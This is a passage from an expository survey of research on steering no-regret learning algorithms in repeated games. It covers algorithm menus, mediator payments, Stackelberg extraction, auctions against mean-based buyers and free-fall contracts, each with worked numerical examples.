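If the steering player keeps repeating a mixture of actions, a no-regret learner ends up best-responding to it, so the learner's menu includes every mixture paired with a best response. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that these pairs and their averages make up the whole menu of every no-swap-regret algorithm, except in degenerate games such as those where two of the learner's actions are identical. All no-swap-regret algorithms therefore let the steering player reach the same outcomes, even if they work very differently. Every other no-regret algorithm allows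 these outcomes and possibly more.

A learner in chicken has only two actions, so no external regret implies no swap regret, and all no-regret algorithms have the same menu, which consists of the distributions with $w\ge y$ and $l\ge c$. A steering player who wants the highest payoff for itself picks the outcome where it goes straight and the learner yields, which gives the learner 1. One who wants the highest combined payoff picks the outcome that gives itself 3.5 and the learner 2. One who wants the best for the learner always yields, and the learner gets 4. So the learner can get anything from 1 to 4 with the same algorithm, depending on what the steering player wants.

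### Which algorithms are Pareto-optimal?

Because the learner doesn't know the steering player's payoffs, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare algorithms across all the payoffs that player might have. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if the learner does at least as well with it in every case and better in some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

Every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal. A learner who always plays its part in its favourite outcome, like the one who always goes straight, is also Pareto-optimal, although it can have high regret. But many standard no-regret algorithms are dominated in some games. These include multiplicative weights and the other follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms, which play the action with the best record after adding a term that smooths their choices.

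The proof relies on the menu outcomes that pay the learner least. A steering player can push a no-regret learner's payoff down to its security level but no further, so every no-regret menu has the same lowest payoff. Suppose a menu has finitely many corners, and one of them pays the learner this minimum but is not on the no-swap-regret menu. The learner could switch to an algorithm whose menu excludes that corner. A steering player who would have picked it then has to pick another outcome, which is never worse for the learner and is better for some steering-player payoffs.

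Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find such a corner in a game adapted from contract design. The learner's payoffs are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steering player plays No** | 0 | −1/6 | −1/2 |
| **Steering player plays Yes** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the first half of the game, the steering player plays Yes two thirds of the time. B and C then tie for best, and playing Yes very slightly more often gets a mean-based learner to choose C, which earns it about 1/6 per round. In the second half, the steering player always plays No. B almost immediately has the highest cumulative payoff and keeps it until the end, so the learner plays B and loses 1/6 per round. Its average payoff over the whole game is 0, which it could have guaranteed by always playing A. Its swap regret is 1/12 per round, because it would have lost nothing in the second half by playing A instead of B. The no-swap-regret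 menu does not include this outcome, so follow-the-regularized-leader is dominated here.

A learner can also add outcomes to the no-swap-regret menu and remain Pareto-optimal, as long as each addition has no external regret and gives the learner more than its security level. There are infinitely many ways to do this. An addition helps the learner when the steering player picks it over something worse for the learner, and hurts when the steering player picks it over something better. Someone with a good guess about the steering player's payoffs can choose additions to suit that guess and still have a no-regret guarantee if it is wrong. The algorithm that dominates follow-the-regularized-leader often has one of these enlarged menus rather than the no-swap-regret menu.

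### Steering by payment

So far, the steering player could influence the learner only through its own actions in the game. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) consider a mediator that does not play but can pay the players, all no-regret learners, for what they do. The mediator wants to move them to an equilibrium of its choice. It could do this by paying them large amounts forever, so the question is how little it can spend.

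Suppose the mediator wants both players in the stag hunt to hunt stag. It can pay anyone who hunts stag a small bonus α, plus another 3 if their partner hunts hare. Hunting stag then yields 4 + α if the partner hunts stag and 3 + α if not, while hunting hare always yields 3. Stag is better by at least α whatever the partner does, so no-regret learners learn to hunt stag almost all the time. Once they do, the mediator rarely pays the extra 3.

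A smaller bonus costs less but gives the players less reason to switch. If a player's average regret is ε, it can hunt hare in at most a fraction ε/α of the rounds. The mediator therefore pays each player at most about

$$\alpha+\frac{3\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

per round, and choosing α near $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ keeps both terms small. For standard algorithms ε shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$, so the average payment shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. In a game sixteen times as long, the average payment is half as large and the total is eight times as large.

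Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that the mediator's total payments must grow as the game goes on, because any fixed budget fails against some no-regret learners. These learners return to the worse equilibrium whenever the payments allow it. The mediator must pay at least a minimum amount each time it gets them to do anything else, so a fixed budget eventually runs out. This is a worst case, and a particular learner may be cheaper to steer.

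The same kind of payment can steer players to any equilibrium in which nobody randomises, even one that leaves a player worse off than before. In chicken, a mediator could move the players from the equilibrium where the learner's payoff is 4 to the one where it is 1. The payments do not make up for the loss, because their average goes to zero.

To reach equilibria in which players randomise, the mediator may also need to send each player private advice. With this advice, it can reach any correlated equilibrium. Games with several moves are harder to steer if the mediator sees only the moves players make and not what they would have done at points the game did not reach. In that case, no fixed cap on the payment per round is enough for all games. If the cap can grow like $T^{1/8}$, steering works again, but the average payment shrinks only like $T^{-1/8}$.

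These methods assume that the mediator knows the players' payoffs. Learning the payoffs through play alone can be very slow because each new test has to outweigh the history left by earlier ones, just as it took 3n rounds to overturn n rounds of hare. Brown and colleagues construct games where the number of rounds needed to find the best commitment against a mean-based learner grows exponentially with the number of actions.

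Payments avoid this problem. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the mediator starts by paying the same amount for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the learner chose and raises the others, keeping the total across actions constant. Over time, the payments cancel out the differences in what the actions are worth to the learner. If one action is worth 0.7 and another 0.3, the average payments settle near 0.8 and 1.2, and the 0.4 difference between them gives the difference in the learner's payoffs. This works against any no-regret learner. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and the total payment needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. With several learners, the mediator also uses signals and payments to hold the others at known actions while it studies one.

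*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* also allows payments that never stop, which can sustain outcomes that are not equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so the mediator has to keep paying each player 2 per round to sustain cooperation. The total of 4 per round equals the gain in the players' combined payoff, before payments, when they move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A mediator would do this only if cooperation were worth more than 4 per round to it. In general, the most the mediator can guarantee itself against all no-regret learners is the highest value, after payments, that it can get from a combination of advice and payments under which no player gains by disobeying the advice. Over $T$ rounds, its average value can come within about $T^{-1/4}$ of this, even if it initially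 knows none of the players' payoffs.

The steering player can also make the payments itself. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies players who let no-regret algorithms play for them and can offer payments to each other's algorithms. It calls a game stable if offering nothing is an equilibrium among the players. The prisoner's dilemma is not stable. If the steering player offers slightly more than 1 whenever the learner cooperates, its own algorithm still learns to defect, and the learner then does better by cooperating and taking the payment. The steering player gets almost 4 per round and the learner slightly more than 1, whereas mutual defection would give each of them 1.

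## How much can be extracted from a learning algorithm?

A steering player that cannot pay its partner can still use its own actions to earn about the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. Deng and colleagues prove this for games where the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning an action that some mixture of the others always matches or beats. The steering player repeats its best commitment, with the same slight tilt that a leader uses to break ties. Every reply except the one the steering player wants then adds to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner cannot choose such replies often.

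In the game between a seller and a buyer, the seller's best commitment was to be careful half the time, which earned it 2.5 per round when the buyer chose premium. Suppose it is careful with probability 1/2 + δ instead. Premium is then worth 2δ more to the buyer than basic, so a buyer whose total regret is at most R chooses basic in at most R/(2δ) rounds. Each of those rounds costs the seller 3, and the tilt costs it δ in every round. Over T rounds, the seller's total therefore falls short of 2.5T by at most

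$$\delta T+\frac{3R}{2\delta}.$$

If R is √T, the best choice of δ gives a shortfall of about 0.24 per round in a game of 10,000 rounds and 0.08 in a game of a million. The total shortfall is on the order of √(TR), which Zhang and colleagues show in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* is essentially the best a steering player can guarantee against no-regret learners in general.

The buyer averages about 0.5, the same as a follower who knew the commitment from the start. This kind of steering therefore helps or hurts a learner in the same games where commitment helps or hurts a follower.

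### When the Stackelberg value is also the ceiling

Deng and colleagues prove that the steering player cannot average noticeably more than the Stackelberg value if the game is constant-sum, the learner has no swap regret, or the learner has only two actions.

In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs always add to the same number. A no-regret learner earns at least about as much as it would by best-responding to the steering player's average mixture over the whole game, so the steering player earns at most about what it would get by committing to that mixture.

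For a learner with no swap regret, the proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Left, no other action would have done much better, so Left is nearly a best response to the mixture that the steering player used across those rounds. The steering player can therefore average at most about its Stackelberg value in them. The same holds for the learner's other actions, and so for the whole game.

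The same ceiling applies to any no-regret learner with two actions, because such a learner also has no swap regret. External regret directly covers every swap except exchanging the two actions, and the gain from that exchange is the gain from replacing Left with Right plus the gain from replacing Right with Left. The buyer in the seller's game has two actions, so the seller can average at most 2.5 against any no-regret buyer in a long game.

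It can take many rounds for the ceiling to limit what the steering player earns. In an example from Hartline, the learner always earns 0 from Left. From Right, it earns a small amount ε if the steering player plays Up and 0 if the steering player plays Down. The steering player earns 1 when it plays Up against Left, and 0 otherwise. The steering player's Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever there is any chance of Up. But if ε is 0.01 and the learner still has swap regret of 0.005 per round, the steering player can play Up half the time against a learner that stays on Left. The steering player then averages 0.5 per round, while the learner forgoes 0.005, a hundredth as much, by not playing Right.

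### Beating the Stackelberg value

A mean-based learner with three or more actions can allow the steering player to do better permanently. Deng and colleagues' example is the game that the five-round history adapted. Here it is with its original payoffs, except that the learner's small bonus for Left, which shrinks as the game gets longer, stands at 0.02:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
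| **Top** | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is still 0. The steering player wants to play Bottom against Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right, and exactly 0 when the learner plays Left.

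Now suppose that the game lasts 2,000 rounds and that the steering player plays Top for the first 1,000 and Bottom for the rest. The learner plays whichever action has the highest total. (An algorithm such as multiplicative weights switches more gradually, which costs the steering player a share of the gain that vanishes in longer games.)

| Rounds | Steering player | Learner | Steering player earns | Learner earns | Totals afterwards: Left, Middle, Right |
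|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 20 | 20, −1,000, 0 |
| 1,001–1,020 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −20 | 0, −980, 0 |
| 1,021–2,000 | Bottom | Right | 1,960 | 0 | −980, 0, 0 |
| Total | | | 1,960 | 0 | |

The steering player averages 0.98. Over the whole game it plays Top and Bottom equally often, and Right is a best response to that mixture. But the learner plays Right only while the steering player is playing Bottom. Middle's total does not recover from the first half until the end of the game.

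The learner earned 0, as it would have by playing Right throughout, so its external regret is 0. Its swap regret is 980, or about half the number of rounds. Middle would have earned it 1 more in each of the 980 rounds in which it played Right, and no replacement would have improved on Left in the earlier rounds.

Nearly all of the 980 that the steering player gains is new surplus, not a transfer from the learner. In the Stackelberg outcome, the steering player earns 0 per round and the learner earns between 0 and 0.02, depending on which of its best commitments the steering player uses. Compared with that outcome, steering raises the steering player's average by 0.98 and lowers the learner's by at most 0.02. If the learner had played Middle in those 980 rounds, it would have gained 980, but the steering player would have lost 1,960 instead of earning 1,960. A steering player that expected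 this would not have played Bottom. Against a learner with no swap regret, the steering player does best by returning to a fixed commitment, which again gives the learner no more than 0.02 per round.

Steering does hurt the learner compared with the Nash equilibrium in which the steering player plays Bottom and the learner plays Middle. There the steering player gets −2 and the learner gets 1. Two ordinary learners can end up at or near this outcome, because Bottom never gives the steering player a lower payoff than Top, and Middle is the best response to Bottom. Compared with this equilibrium, steering gives the steering player about 3 more per round and the learner 1 less, so their combined payoff rises by about 2.

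Hartline explains why the plan fails against a learner with no swap regret. A standard way to build such a learner, due to Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each action. Each algorithm weights a round by the probability the learner gave its action in that round. The algorithm for Right therefore has almost no data from the first half of the game. When the learner moves to Right, this algorithm starts from a nearly empty record, Middle immediately takes the lead, and the learner moves on to Middle. This protection slows learning, and with k actions the learner may need about k times as many rounds to reach the same regret guarantee.

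### A buyer who pays everything

The auction that lures a bidding algorithm with cheap items relies on the same delay, but there the learner may lose exactly what the steering player gains. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers a single buyer one item per round. The buyer's value for the item changes at random from round to round, and only the buyer sees it. The buyer chooses bids with a no-regret algorithm that keeps a separate record for each value.

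If the seller charges the best fixed price every round, a no-regret buyer will learn to buy whenever its value is above that price. The seller then earns the Stackelberg value in this setting. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller can instead collect almost the full value that a mean-based buyer places on the item.

For example, suppose a single bid wins the item for free in the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and at a price of 1 after that. If the item is worth 0.5 to the buyer in every round, the buyer has gained 250 by round 500. It then loses 0.5 per round but keeps bidding, because the bid's total payoff stays above zero until the last round. By the end, it has paid 500 for items worth 500. It has no regret, since staying out would also have earned it nothing.

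A seller who knew the buyer's value could have charged just under 0.5 in every round. The free rounds are useful because they work without that knowledge. If the item is worth only 0.25 to the buyer, the buyer has gained 125 from the same bid by round 500 and then loses 0.75 per round. It gives up after about 167 more rounds, having again paid as much as the items were worth to it.

This bid alone would not collect everything. The buyer with a value of 0.25 stops buying two thirds of the way through, and one with a value of 1 keeps the 500 that it saved in the free rounds. The full auction has several bids that stop being free at different times. As *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) points out, the seller has to get the buyer to choose a different bid for each possible value, hand over the item every round, and still charge the full value without knowing it. (The same work extends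 the result to several buyers.)

The buyer ends up with about nothing, but whether this is a loss depends on what the best fixed price would have left it. Suppose the item is worth 1 in some rounds and 0.5 in the others:

| Share of rounds with value 1 | Best fixed price | Seller and buyer at that price | Seller and buyer under full extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0 |
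| 60% | 1 | 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0 |

In the first row, the buyer always gets the item under either scheme, and extraction transfers 0.2 per round from buyer to seller. In the second row, the item goes unsold in 40% of rounds under the fixed price. Under extraction, it also sells in those rounds, which creates surplus of 0.2 per round. The seller keeps all of this surplus, and the buyer is no worse off.

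The auction that collects the item's full value to the buyer is unusual because it leads the buyer to bid far above that value. In ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, bidding above one's value never helps. If the buyer rules out such bids, the seller does best by charging winning bids in full and lowering the minimum bid over time. For some distributions of values, this earns many times as much as the best fixed price but only a small fraction of what the item is worth to the buyer.

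Braverman and colleagues also construct a simple no-regret algorithm against which the seller can earn no more than by posting the best fixed price. Their algorithm resembles those with low swap regret. Hartline notes that in games with private information, such as this one, the learner generally needs a stronger guarantee than low swap regret to be safe from this kind of steering.

Braverman and colleagues motivate the study of such buyers with evidence by Denis Nekipelov and others that bidding on the search engine Bing is largely consistent with no-regret learning. This evidence does not show that the bidders are mean-based, as full extraction requires. Full extraction also requires the buyer's values to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. *Prior-Free Dynamic Auctions with Low Regret Buyers* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) drops this assumption.

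### Small gains in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, everything the steering player gains comes from the learner, and the gain per round shrinks to nothing as the game gets longer. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, express this as a budget. Let v be the value of the game, which is the steering player's security level, and let g be the payoff that its average mixture over the whole game would guarantee it in a single round. Its total surplus above vT is then

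$$R_{\text{ext}}-T\,(v-g).$$

Since g cannot exceed v, the surplus is at most the learner's regret. To keep any surplus in a long game, the steering player must stay close to its safest mixture on average, though not in every round.

A penalty kicker can still gain something from a goalkeeper who learns. The kicker wins 1 from the goalkeeper if they choose different sides and loses 1 if they choose the same side. Suppose the goalkeeper uses exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.01, and the kicker alternates between left and right. After each kick to the left, the goalkeeper dives left with a probability of about 0.505, so the next kick, to the right, earns the kicker 0.01 on average. The goalkeeper is then equally likely to dive either way, so the next kick to the left earns 0 on average. Over 10,000 kicks the kicker gains about 50, which equals the goalkeeper's regret, whereas a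 kicker who chose sides at random would gain nothing on average.

This calculation assumes that the goalkeeper keeps a perfect record and never changes its learning rate. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that errors in the record do not, in general, protect the learner when its learning rate also falls over time. Under their conditions on the errors and the learning rate, a steering player that repeats one fixed mixture gains at most a constant total, however long the game lasts. But a steering player that varies its play can often gain a total that keeps growing. When the learning rate falls like 1/√t, this total can grow like √T, as it does without errors.

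One way to do this is to alternate, as the kicker did. Another uses the mixture the learner settles on when several of its actions are equally good. Suppose the goalkeeper has two equally good ways of diving left and one of diving right. Against evenly mixed kicks, all three do equally well, and a goalkeeper that spreads its choices evenly dives left two thirds of the time. A kick to the right then earns 1/3 on average. If the kicker always kicked right, the goalkeeper would soon adapt, so the kicker favours the right only slightly. As the learning rate falls, the kicker's earlier bias has less influence on the goalkeeper, so the kicker can keep favouring the right. The kicker needs to know the goalkeeper's update rule and average behaviour, but not see the errors.

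Errors can reduce the gain if they accumulate in the record and the learning rate falls slowly enough. They eventually outweigh the evidence from the kicks, so the goalkeeper nearly always has a strong preference for one side and hardly reacts to the last kick. With a learning rate that falls like $t^{-1/4}$, the gain from alternating grows like $T^{3/4}$ without errors but only like $\sqrt{T}$ when they accumulate.

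### What the steering player must know and compute

The plans above require different amounts of information. To earn the Stackelberg value, the steering player needs to know which of the learner's actions is the best response to each mixture. Zhang and colleagues show that a good estimate is enough, because the steering player can choose a mixture at a safe distance from the point where the learner's best response would change. The steering player can make this estimate early in the game, as long as the share of rounds it takes approaches zero as the game gets longer.

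How the steering player estimates the learner's payoffs depends on the learner's algorithm. If the learner has two actions and always moves towards the better reply to the last mixture it faced, the direction of each move shows which action is better against that mixture. The steering player can then mix two of its own actions and repeatedly halve the range of probabilities to find the mixture that makes the learner indifferent. If it knows the learner's update formula and step sizes and can observe the learner's mixed strategies, it can calculate payoff differences from the size of each change. With exponential weights and a learning rate of 0.1, for example, odds that move from 1:1 to about 1.105:1 after one round show that one action's payoff was 1 higher than the other's. If the updates are noisy, the steering player has to repeat each test and average the results.

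To beat the Stackelberg value, the steering player needs to know more than the learner's payoffs. In the three-action game, the plan works because the learner is mean-based and the steering player knows when the game ends. If the game continued past round 2,000 and the steering player kept playing Bottom, the learner would switch to Middle and the steering player would lose 2 per round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite work by Guru Guruganesh and others on repeated contracts, where both sides sometimes gain from steering. In that work, uncertainty about the length of the game also reduces the contract designer's advantage.

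Even with full information, finding the best plan may take too much computation. Deng and colleagues treat the learner's record as a point that the steering player moves. They show that the steering player needs to change its mixture only when the learner is about to change its action, but they leave open how to compute the point's best path. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, any polynomial-time method must fall short of the best total by at least a constant amount per round in some games against multiplicative weights.

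The proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance between cities is 1 or 2 and the goal is to find the shortest tour. Each of the steering player's actions represents a trip from one city to another. Even finding a tour only slightly longer than the shortest is hard, and the proof carries this difficulty over to steering. The constant amount lost per round may therefore be very small.

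This result gives learners only limited protection. The number of actions in the hard games grows with the number of rounds, so the proof does not cover a small game like the three-action example. Assos and colleagues also list cases where efficient methods exist, including auctions, contracts and games where each player has two actions. The hardness also applies only to finding the best possible plan. A steering player that knows both players' payoffs can still find its Stackelberg commitment quickly, by solving one linear program for each of the learner's actions and choosing the best result.

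## When does steering leave the learner better off?

In the stag hunt, steering helps the learner because both players prefer the same equilibrium. In a contract, the steering player pays the learner out of its own earnings, but *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows that both can still gain.

In this model, the steering player is a principal who hires an agent, the learner, to work on a project. The agent chooses how much effort to put in and bears the cost. The principal sees how the project turns out but not the effort, so it can only pay for results. Under a linear contract, the principal gives the agent a share of whatever the project earns, and it may change that share from round to round. The agent is mean-based, so it chooses the effort level with the highest total payoff so far.

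In a free-fall contract, the principal offers the same payment for some number of rounds and then pays nothing until the game ends. The agent keeps working after the payments stop because its total payoff from working is still high. It shifts to lower levels of effort as their total payoffs overtake those of higher levels, and in the meantime the principal keeps everything the project earns.

### Paying first and then not at all

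Suppose that a successful project is worth 1 to the principal and a failed one is worth 0:

| Agent's effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

The learner has the same payoffs here as in the Yes/No game where follow-the-regularized-leader was dominated. A principal who repeats one contract must offer a share of at least 1/3 to get moderate effort and at least 2/3 to get full effort. The principal earns 1/3 per round with either minimum share, because it keeps 2/3 of a success half the time or 1/3 of a success every time. The agent earns 0 per round from the smaller share and 1/6 from the larger one.

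Now suppose the game lasts 1,200 rounds, and the principal offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 and nothing after that. In the first half, the agent makes full effort and earns about 100, while the principal earns 200. Moderate effort would also have earned the agent about 100. Once the pay stops, full effort loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort loses only 1/6, so the agent switches to moderate effort almost at once. Over the remaining 600 rounds, the agent loses the 100 it had earned, while the principal earns another 300 without paying anything.

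| Average per round | Principal | Agent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Fixed share of 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Free fall | 5/12 | 0 | 5/12 |

Compared with the smaller fixed share, free fall adds 1/12 to the surplus per round, and the principal keeps all of it. Compared with the larger share, the agent loses 1/6, half of which goes to the principal and half of which is lost. The principal is indifferent between the two fixed contracts, so we can't tell from the example alone which comparison is right. If full effort cost the agent slightly more, the principal's best fixed share would be 1/3, and the agent would have lost nothing from free fall. If it cost slightly less, the best fixed share would be about 2/3, and the agent would have lost about 1/6.

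### Where the fall stops

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, among linear contracts, no plan earns the principal more against mean-based agents in general than the best free fall. The agent chooses its effort based only on the average share it has been offered so far. While the agent stays at one effort level, the principal can therefore replace a changing series of offers with their average without changing either payoff. If the principal is still paying something after the agent has begun to cut its effort, the principal earns more by making that payment earlier, because the agent then stays at the higher level for longer and the principal keeps its part of a larger reward. Repeating this step moves every payment to the start of the game.

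A modified proof extends the result to any payment schedule that the principal can only scale up or down. If the principal can also change how it rewards different outcomes relative to each other, free fall may not be best. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find a project with four possible outcomes where the best free fall earns at most 0.753 per round and another plan earns at least 0.764.

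The agent's final payoff also depends only on the average share over the whole game. The agent switches from one effort level to another when their totals are equal, so its own earnings match the highest total. It ends with what its best single effort level would have earned at the average share. In the example above, the average share is 1/3, so the agent earns 0. An agent under linear contracts therefore gains from steering when the average share is higher than the principal's best fixed share.

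This cannot happen in a project with only two levels of effort above none, if the best fixed contract buys the lower level. With three, it can:

| Effort | Cost | Project earns | Lowest share that buys it | Principal earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 10 | 3/5 | 4 | 2 |
| Heavy | 12 | 20 | 4/5 | 4 | 4 |

All three fixed contracts earn the principal 4. Suppose that a tiny difference in the project's earnings makes it prefer the one that buys light effort, so the agent earns nothing. In a game of 1,000 rounds, its best free fall goes as follows:

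| Rounds | Share offered | Effort | Principal earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–750 | 4/5 | Heavy | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 751–1,000 | 0 | Medium | 2,500 | −1,000 |
| Average | 3/5 | | 5.5 | 2 |

Both players are better off than under the fixed contract, where they earn 4 and 0. The added surplus comes from heavy effort, which produces 8 more than it costs, compared with 4 more for light effort. A principal limited to one fixed share has no reason to pay for heavy effort because the whole gain would go to the agent. With free fall, the principal pays for heavy effort first and later recovers some of the money through unpaid work.

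The agent keeps 2 per round because the principal would earn less by taking it. By round 1,000, the totals for medium and light effort are equal, and after that the agent would choose only light effort. Unpaid light effort earns the principal 5 per round, less than its average of 5.5. To push the agent's payoff down to 0 within 1,000 rounds, the principal would have to stop paying after round 250, which would lower its own average to about 5.17.

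This result also holds when the three fixed contracts are not nearly tied. If medium and heavy effort cost 4.1 and 12.3, the light-effort contract is clearly the best fixed one, because the other two earn the principal only 3.8 and 3.6. Free fall then earns the principal about 5.16 and the agent 2.1. If the tie breaks in favour of heavy effort instead, the fixed contract gives the agent 4, and free fall lowers the agent's payoff by 2 per round.

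### How large the joint gain can be

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that for some projects with n effort levels, free fall increases the players' combined payoff by a factor of order n and the agent's by a factor of order log n. The result still holds under small independent changes to the rewards, so these projects are not isolated cases.

A simplified version of their construction shows where the two rates come from. At effort level k the project earns $2^k$, and the costs are set so that $1-2^{-k}$ is the lowest share that gets the agent to choose this level. The principal then earns 1 from every such contract, while the agent earns (k − 1)/2. Again, suppose a tiny difference makes the principal choose level 1, where the agent earns 0.

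In free fall, the agent passes through the levels from the top down. Each level earns the principal half as much per round as the one above it, but the agent stays there about twice as long. Every level therefore adds about half a unit to the principal's average, so the average grows in proportion to n. The principal ends the fall at the lowest level where unpaid work still earns it more than its average. Since level k earns $2^k$, this level is close to the logarithm of n, and the agent's payoff is about half that logarithm.

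| Effort levels | Best fixed contract: principal, agent | Free fall: principal, agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 0 | 4.1, 1 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 47.3, 2.5 |

The agent gains in both rows, but its share of the new surplus falls from about a quarter to about a twentieth. The second row is also far from any real contract, because the game would have to last more than $2^{100}$ rounds for the agent to spend even one round at level 99. The examples with three and ten levels are better evidence that free fall could help a real agent.

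### When a weaker guarantee earns more

In the project with light, medium and heavy effort, the agent has no external regret, because medium effort throughout would have earned it the same 2,000 it actually earned. It does have swap regret, because it received nothing for its medium effort in the last 250 rounds and would have earned 4 more per round by doing no work.

An agent with no swap regret would stop working soon after the pay stopped. Against such an agent, the principal cannot do noticeably better than its best fixed contract, so it offers a share of 1/5 throughout and the agent earns about 0. The agent avoids losing 1,000 on unpaid work at the end of the game but misses out on the 3,000 it would have earned before that.

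Guruganesh and colleagues explain this through correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. In some games, a coarse correlated equilibrium is better for both players than any correlated equilibrium, and learners with no swap regret cannot reach it. Free fall is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because the principal has a great deal of regret. It would have earned much more by never paying, if the agent had worked just as hard. But the explanation still applies if we consider only the learner's regret. Because no regret is a weaker guarantee than no swap regret, it leaves the principal more outcomes to choose from, and in this project one of the additional outcomes is better for both.

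Brown and colleagues found a game where a player can gain from a weaker guarantee even though its partner has no swap regret. The player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Centre** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both have no swap regret, the player always averages 0. It cannot keep playing Centre against Middle, because Bottom would earn 1 more. If the player drops Centre, its partner has no reason to play Middle. That leaves Right, but the player's best response to Right is Top, and the partner answers Top with Left.

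If the player only has to avoid external regret, its average payoff is at least 0 and can be as high as 1. It averages 1 if, in half of the rounds, it plays Centre two thirds of the time and Bottom one third while its partner plays Middle, which earns the player 1/3 per round, and in the other half it plays Top two thirds of the time and Bottom one third while its partner plays Right, which earns it 5/3. Playing only Top or only Bottom would also have averaged 1, so the player has no external regret. In this game, weakening the guarantee can only help, but how much it helps depends on the algorithms both players use.

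A player can also earn more by giving up the no-swap-regret guarantee altogether. Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game where all Nash equilibria involve randomising, if both players have no swap regret, at least one of them would earn more by switching to its best fixed commitment. Zero-sum games are among the exceptions.

One objection is that a learner does not choose its algorithm for a single favourable game. The mean-based rule that earns the agent 2 in the contract above also lets an auctioneer extract a buyer's full value, leaving the buyer with nothing. Even among contracts, the rule helps the agent in some projects and hurts it in others, and the agent may not know enough about the principal's payoffs to tell which it faces. Guruganesh and colleagues accept that the agent is worse off in many cases, and claim only that a weaker worst-case guarantee can give better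 results outside the worst case.

Besides using a mean-based rule or one with no swap regret, a learner can add selected outcomes to the no-swap-regret menu, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed. The free fall that gives the agent a payoff of 2 can be added because it leaves no external regret and its payoff exceeds the agent's security level of 0. The agent could therefore allow this outcome without accepting every other outcome that a mean-based rule allows.

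### When the principal does not know how long the game will last

All of these plans depend on knowing the last round. In the first example, the principal stops paying after round 600 because it expects 1,200 rounds. If the game ends at round 600, the principal has averaged 1/3, the same as with a fixed contract. If the game continues past round 1,200 and the principal still pays nothing, the agent stops working, and by round 1,500 the principal's average is back to 1/3. The agent, by contrast, can avoid regret without knowing when the game will end.

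The principal can limit the damage by offering a share of 1/3 from round 1,200 on. It then earns 1/3 per round and keeps the extra 100 from the free fall. Its advantage over the fixed contract falls from 25% at round 1,200 to 12.5% at round 2,400 and 2.5% at round 12,000.

More elaborate plans can do better, but only up to a point. Guruganesh and colleagues treat the average share offered so far as a stock that the principal builds up by paying and uses up in free fall. To stay ahead of the fixed contract by a constant percentage, the principal has to keep running this stock down, and it eventually runs out. For the first example, their bound implies that no plan can guarantee a proportional advantage of ε at every possible ending if the longest possible game is more than

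$$e^{1/(2\varepsilon)}$$

times as long as the shortest. For an advantage of 10%, this ratio is about 148. Randomising between plans does not help the principal get around the bound. Some advantage does remain for any fixed ratio, provided that free fall beats the fixed contract when the length is known, but it shrinks as the ratio grows.

If this uncertainty leads the principal to return to its best fixed contract, the agent is better off if free fall would have hurt it and worse off if free fall would have helped it.

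### When manipulation corrects the learner's mistakes

A learner can also gain from steering because its own learning rule is faulty. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026), the learner is a leader who sets incentives for a follower. The incentives depend on the follower's type, a number that affects both players' costs and that only the follower knows. The leader estimates the type from noisy observations of the follower's actions. The follower knows how the leader does this and can influence the estimate by departing, within a budget, from its best action for the current round.

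In their example, the type is either 1 or −1, and the leader uses a crude rule based only on the latest observation. If the type is 1, its estimate averages about 0.46. The follower would like the leader to believe that the type is 3, so it pushes the estimate upward, which at first also brings it closer to the truth. The leader's loss is measured against what it could achieve if it knew the type and controlled both players' actions:

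| Follower's budget per round | Leader's average loss per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1461 |
| 0.0003 | 0.1457 |
| 0.0012 | 0.1461 |
| 0.01 | 0.1546 |

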